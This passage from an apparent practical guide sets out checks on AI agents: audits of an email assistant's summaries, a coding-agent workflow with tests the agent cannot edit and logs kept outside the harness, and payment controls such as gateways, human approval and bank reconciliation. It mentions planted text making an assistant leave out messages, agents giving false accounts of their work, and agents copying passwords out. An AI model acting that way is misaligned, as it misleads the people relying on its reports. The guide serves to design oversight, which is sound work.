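- On a random day, read the inbox itself and compare it with the assistant's summary, because planted text can make an assistant leave a message out.

The drafts are a simple way to tie approval to one exact action, and they need no new software. To enforce the rule, the user has to remove the assistant's permission to send, or use a service that can limit its sending to known contacts. Otherwise a compromised assistant could send the message anyway.

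A user who checks ten messages a week, at 45 seconds each, reaches 149 checks in 15 weeks and spends less than eight minutes a week. Signed receipts and a second record are hard to justify here, since the user usually doesn't run the harness and the mail provider already keeps a record. These checks won't reveal a private message that the assistant read and passed on through another service, so the assistant shouldn't have web access that it doesn't need.

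### A coding agent

Programmers can undo most changes until they release them, so checking afterward loses little, and programs can do most of the work.

1. Before the run, note the latest commit and copy any files that Git ignores to a place where the agent can't write.
2. Run the agent under an account without administrator rights. Save its traffic with the model and the exit codes of its programs outside the harness.
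3. When the agent stops, cut off its access and run tests that it couldn't edit.
4. Compare the changed files with the report. If the agent says it read every file, compare that claim with what reached the model.
5. Release only the commit that passed.

The second record takes the most setup. A programmer who asks only for small edits can skip it, since the tests and the file comparison cover most of the agent's claims. It is more useful for long reviews, where false claims are very common and a file comparison can't show what the agent read.

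A company that may need to explain a release months later could use a collector like the one in *Agentic process evidence*, which signs a statement listing the hash of every session log and the identifier of the work the log belongs to. An auditor could then find the session behind a release and confirm that nobody has changed its logs since. The collector should take events from outside the harness where possible.

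Good tests can still miss a fault, and none of these steps stops an agent from copying a password to an outside server. The simplest protection against that copying is to block every network connection the task doesn't need.

### A company's payment agent

Payments justify the most expensive checks, because a single mistake can cost thousands of dollars and the company may never recover the money.

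| When | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before any payment | Limits on amounts and payees in a gateway that holds the only bank login | The agent can't bypass the gateway or talk it into an exception |
| Before a large payment or one to a new account | A person approves the exact amount and account on a separate device | This is the last moment to avoid the whole loss |
| Every day | The accounting software gets the payments from the bank and compares them with the agent's log in both directions | The bank's record doesn't depend on the agent, the harness or the gateway |
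| After the expected settlement date | The same software reads each payment's status again | A payment can fail or bounce after the agent reports it |
| Every week | A person compares a random sample of small payments with the invoices and orders | Many small errors can add up without reaching any limit |

Companies can already buy software that enforces such limits. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) describes a demonstration of ServiceNow's AI Passport in which an agent allowed to issue refunds under $25 issued one for $18. The limit was outside the model, so no text the agent read could raise it.

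Requiring a person's approval only for large and unfamiliar payments keeps the number of requests low enough for people to read each one. By the earlier arithmetic, requiring it for every $500 payment would be worthwhile, since a decision takes less than a minute and the check is worth up to $9. But that assumes the approver catches 90% of the false ones, and people who see dozens of requests a day probably won't.

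The approver also needs the power to say no. The research institute Data & Society (2026) stresses that people can act on what they find only if their organization gives them the time, authority and resources. A clerk who has to clear 200 invoices by noon and needs a manager's permission to stop one lacks the time and authority.

The company should draw the weekly sample after the payments have gone out, using a program that the agent can't read, and someone who doesn't approve payments should check it. The biggest remaining danger is a false account number in the company's supplier list, because a payment to that account would pass the limits, the approval screen and the comparison with the bank. Before anyone adds or changes an account on that list, someone should call the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice or the agent.
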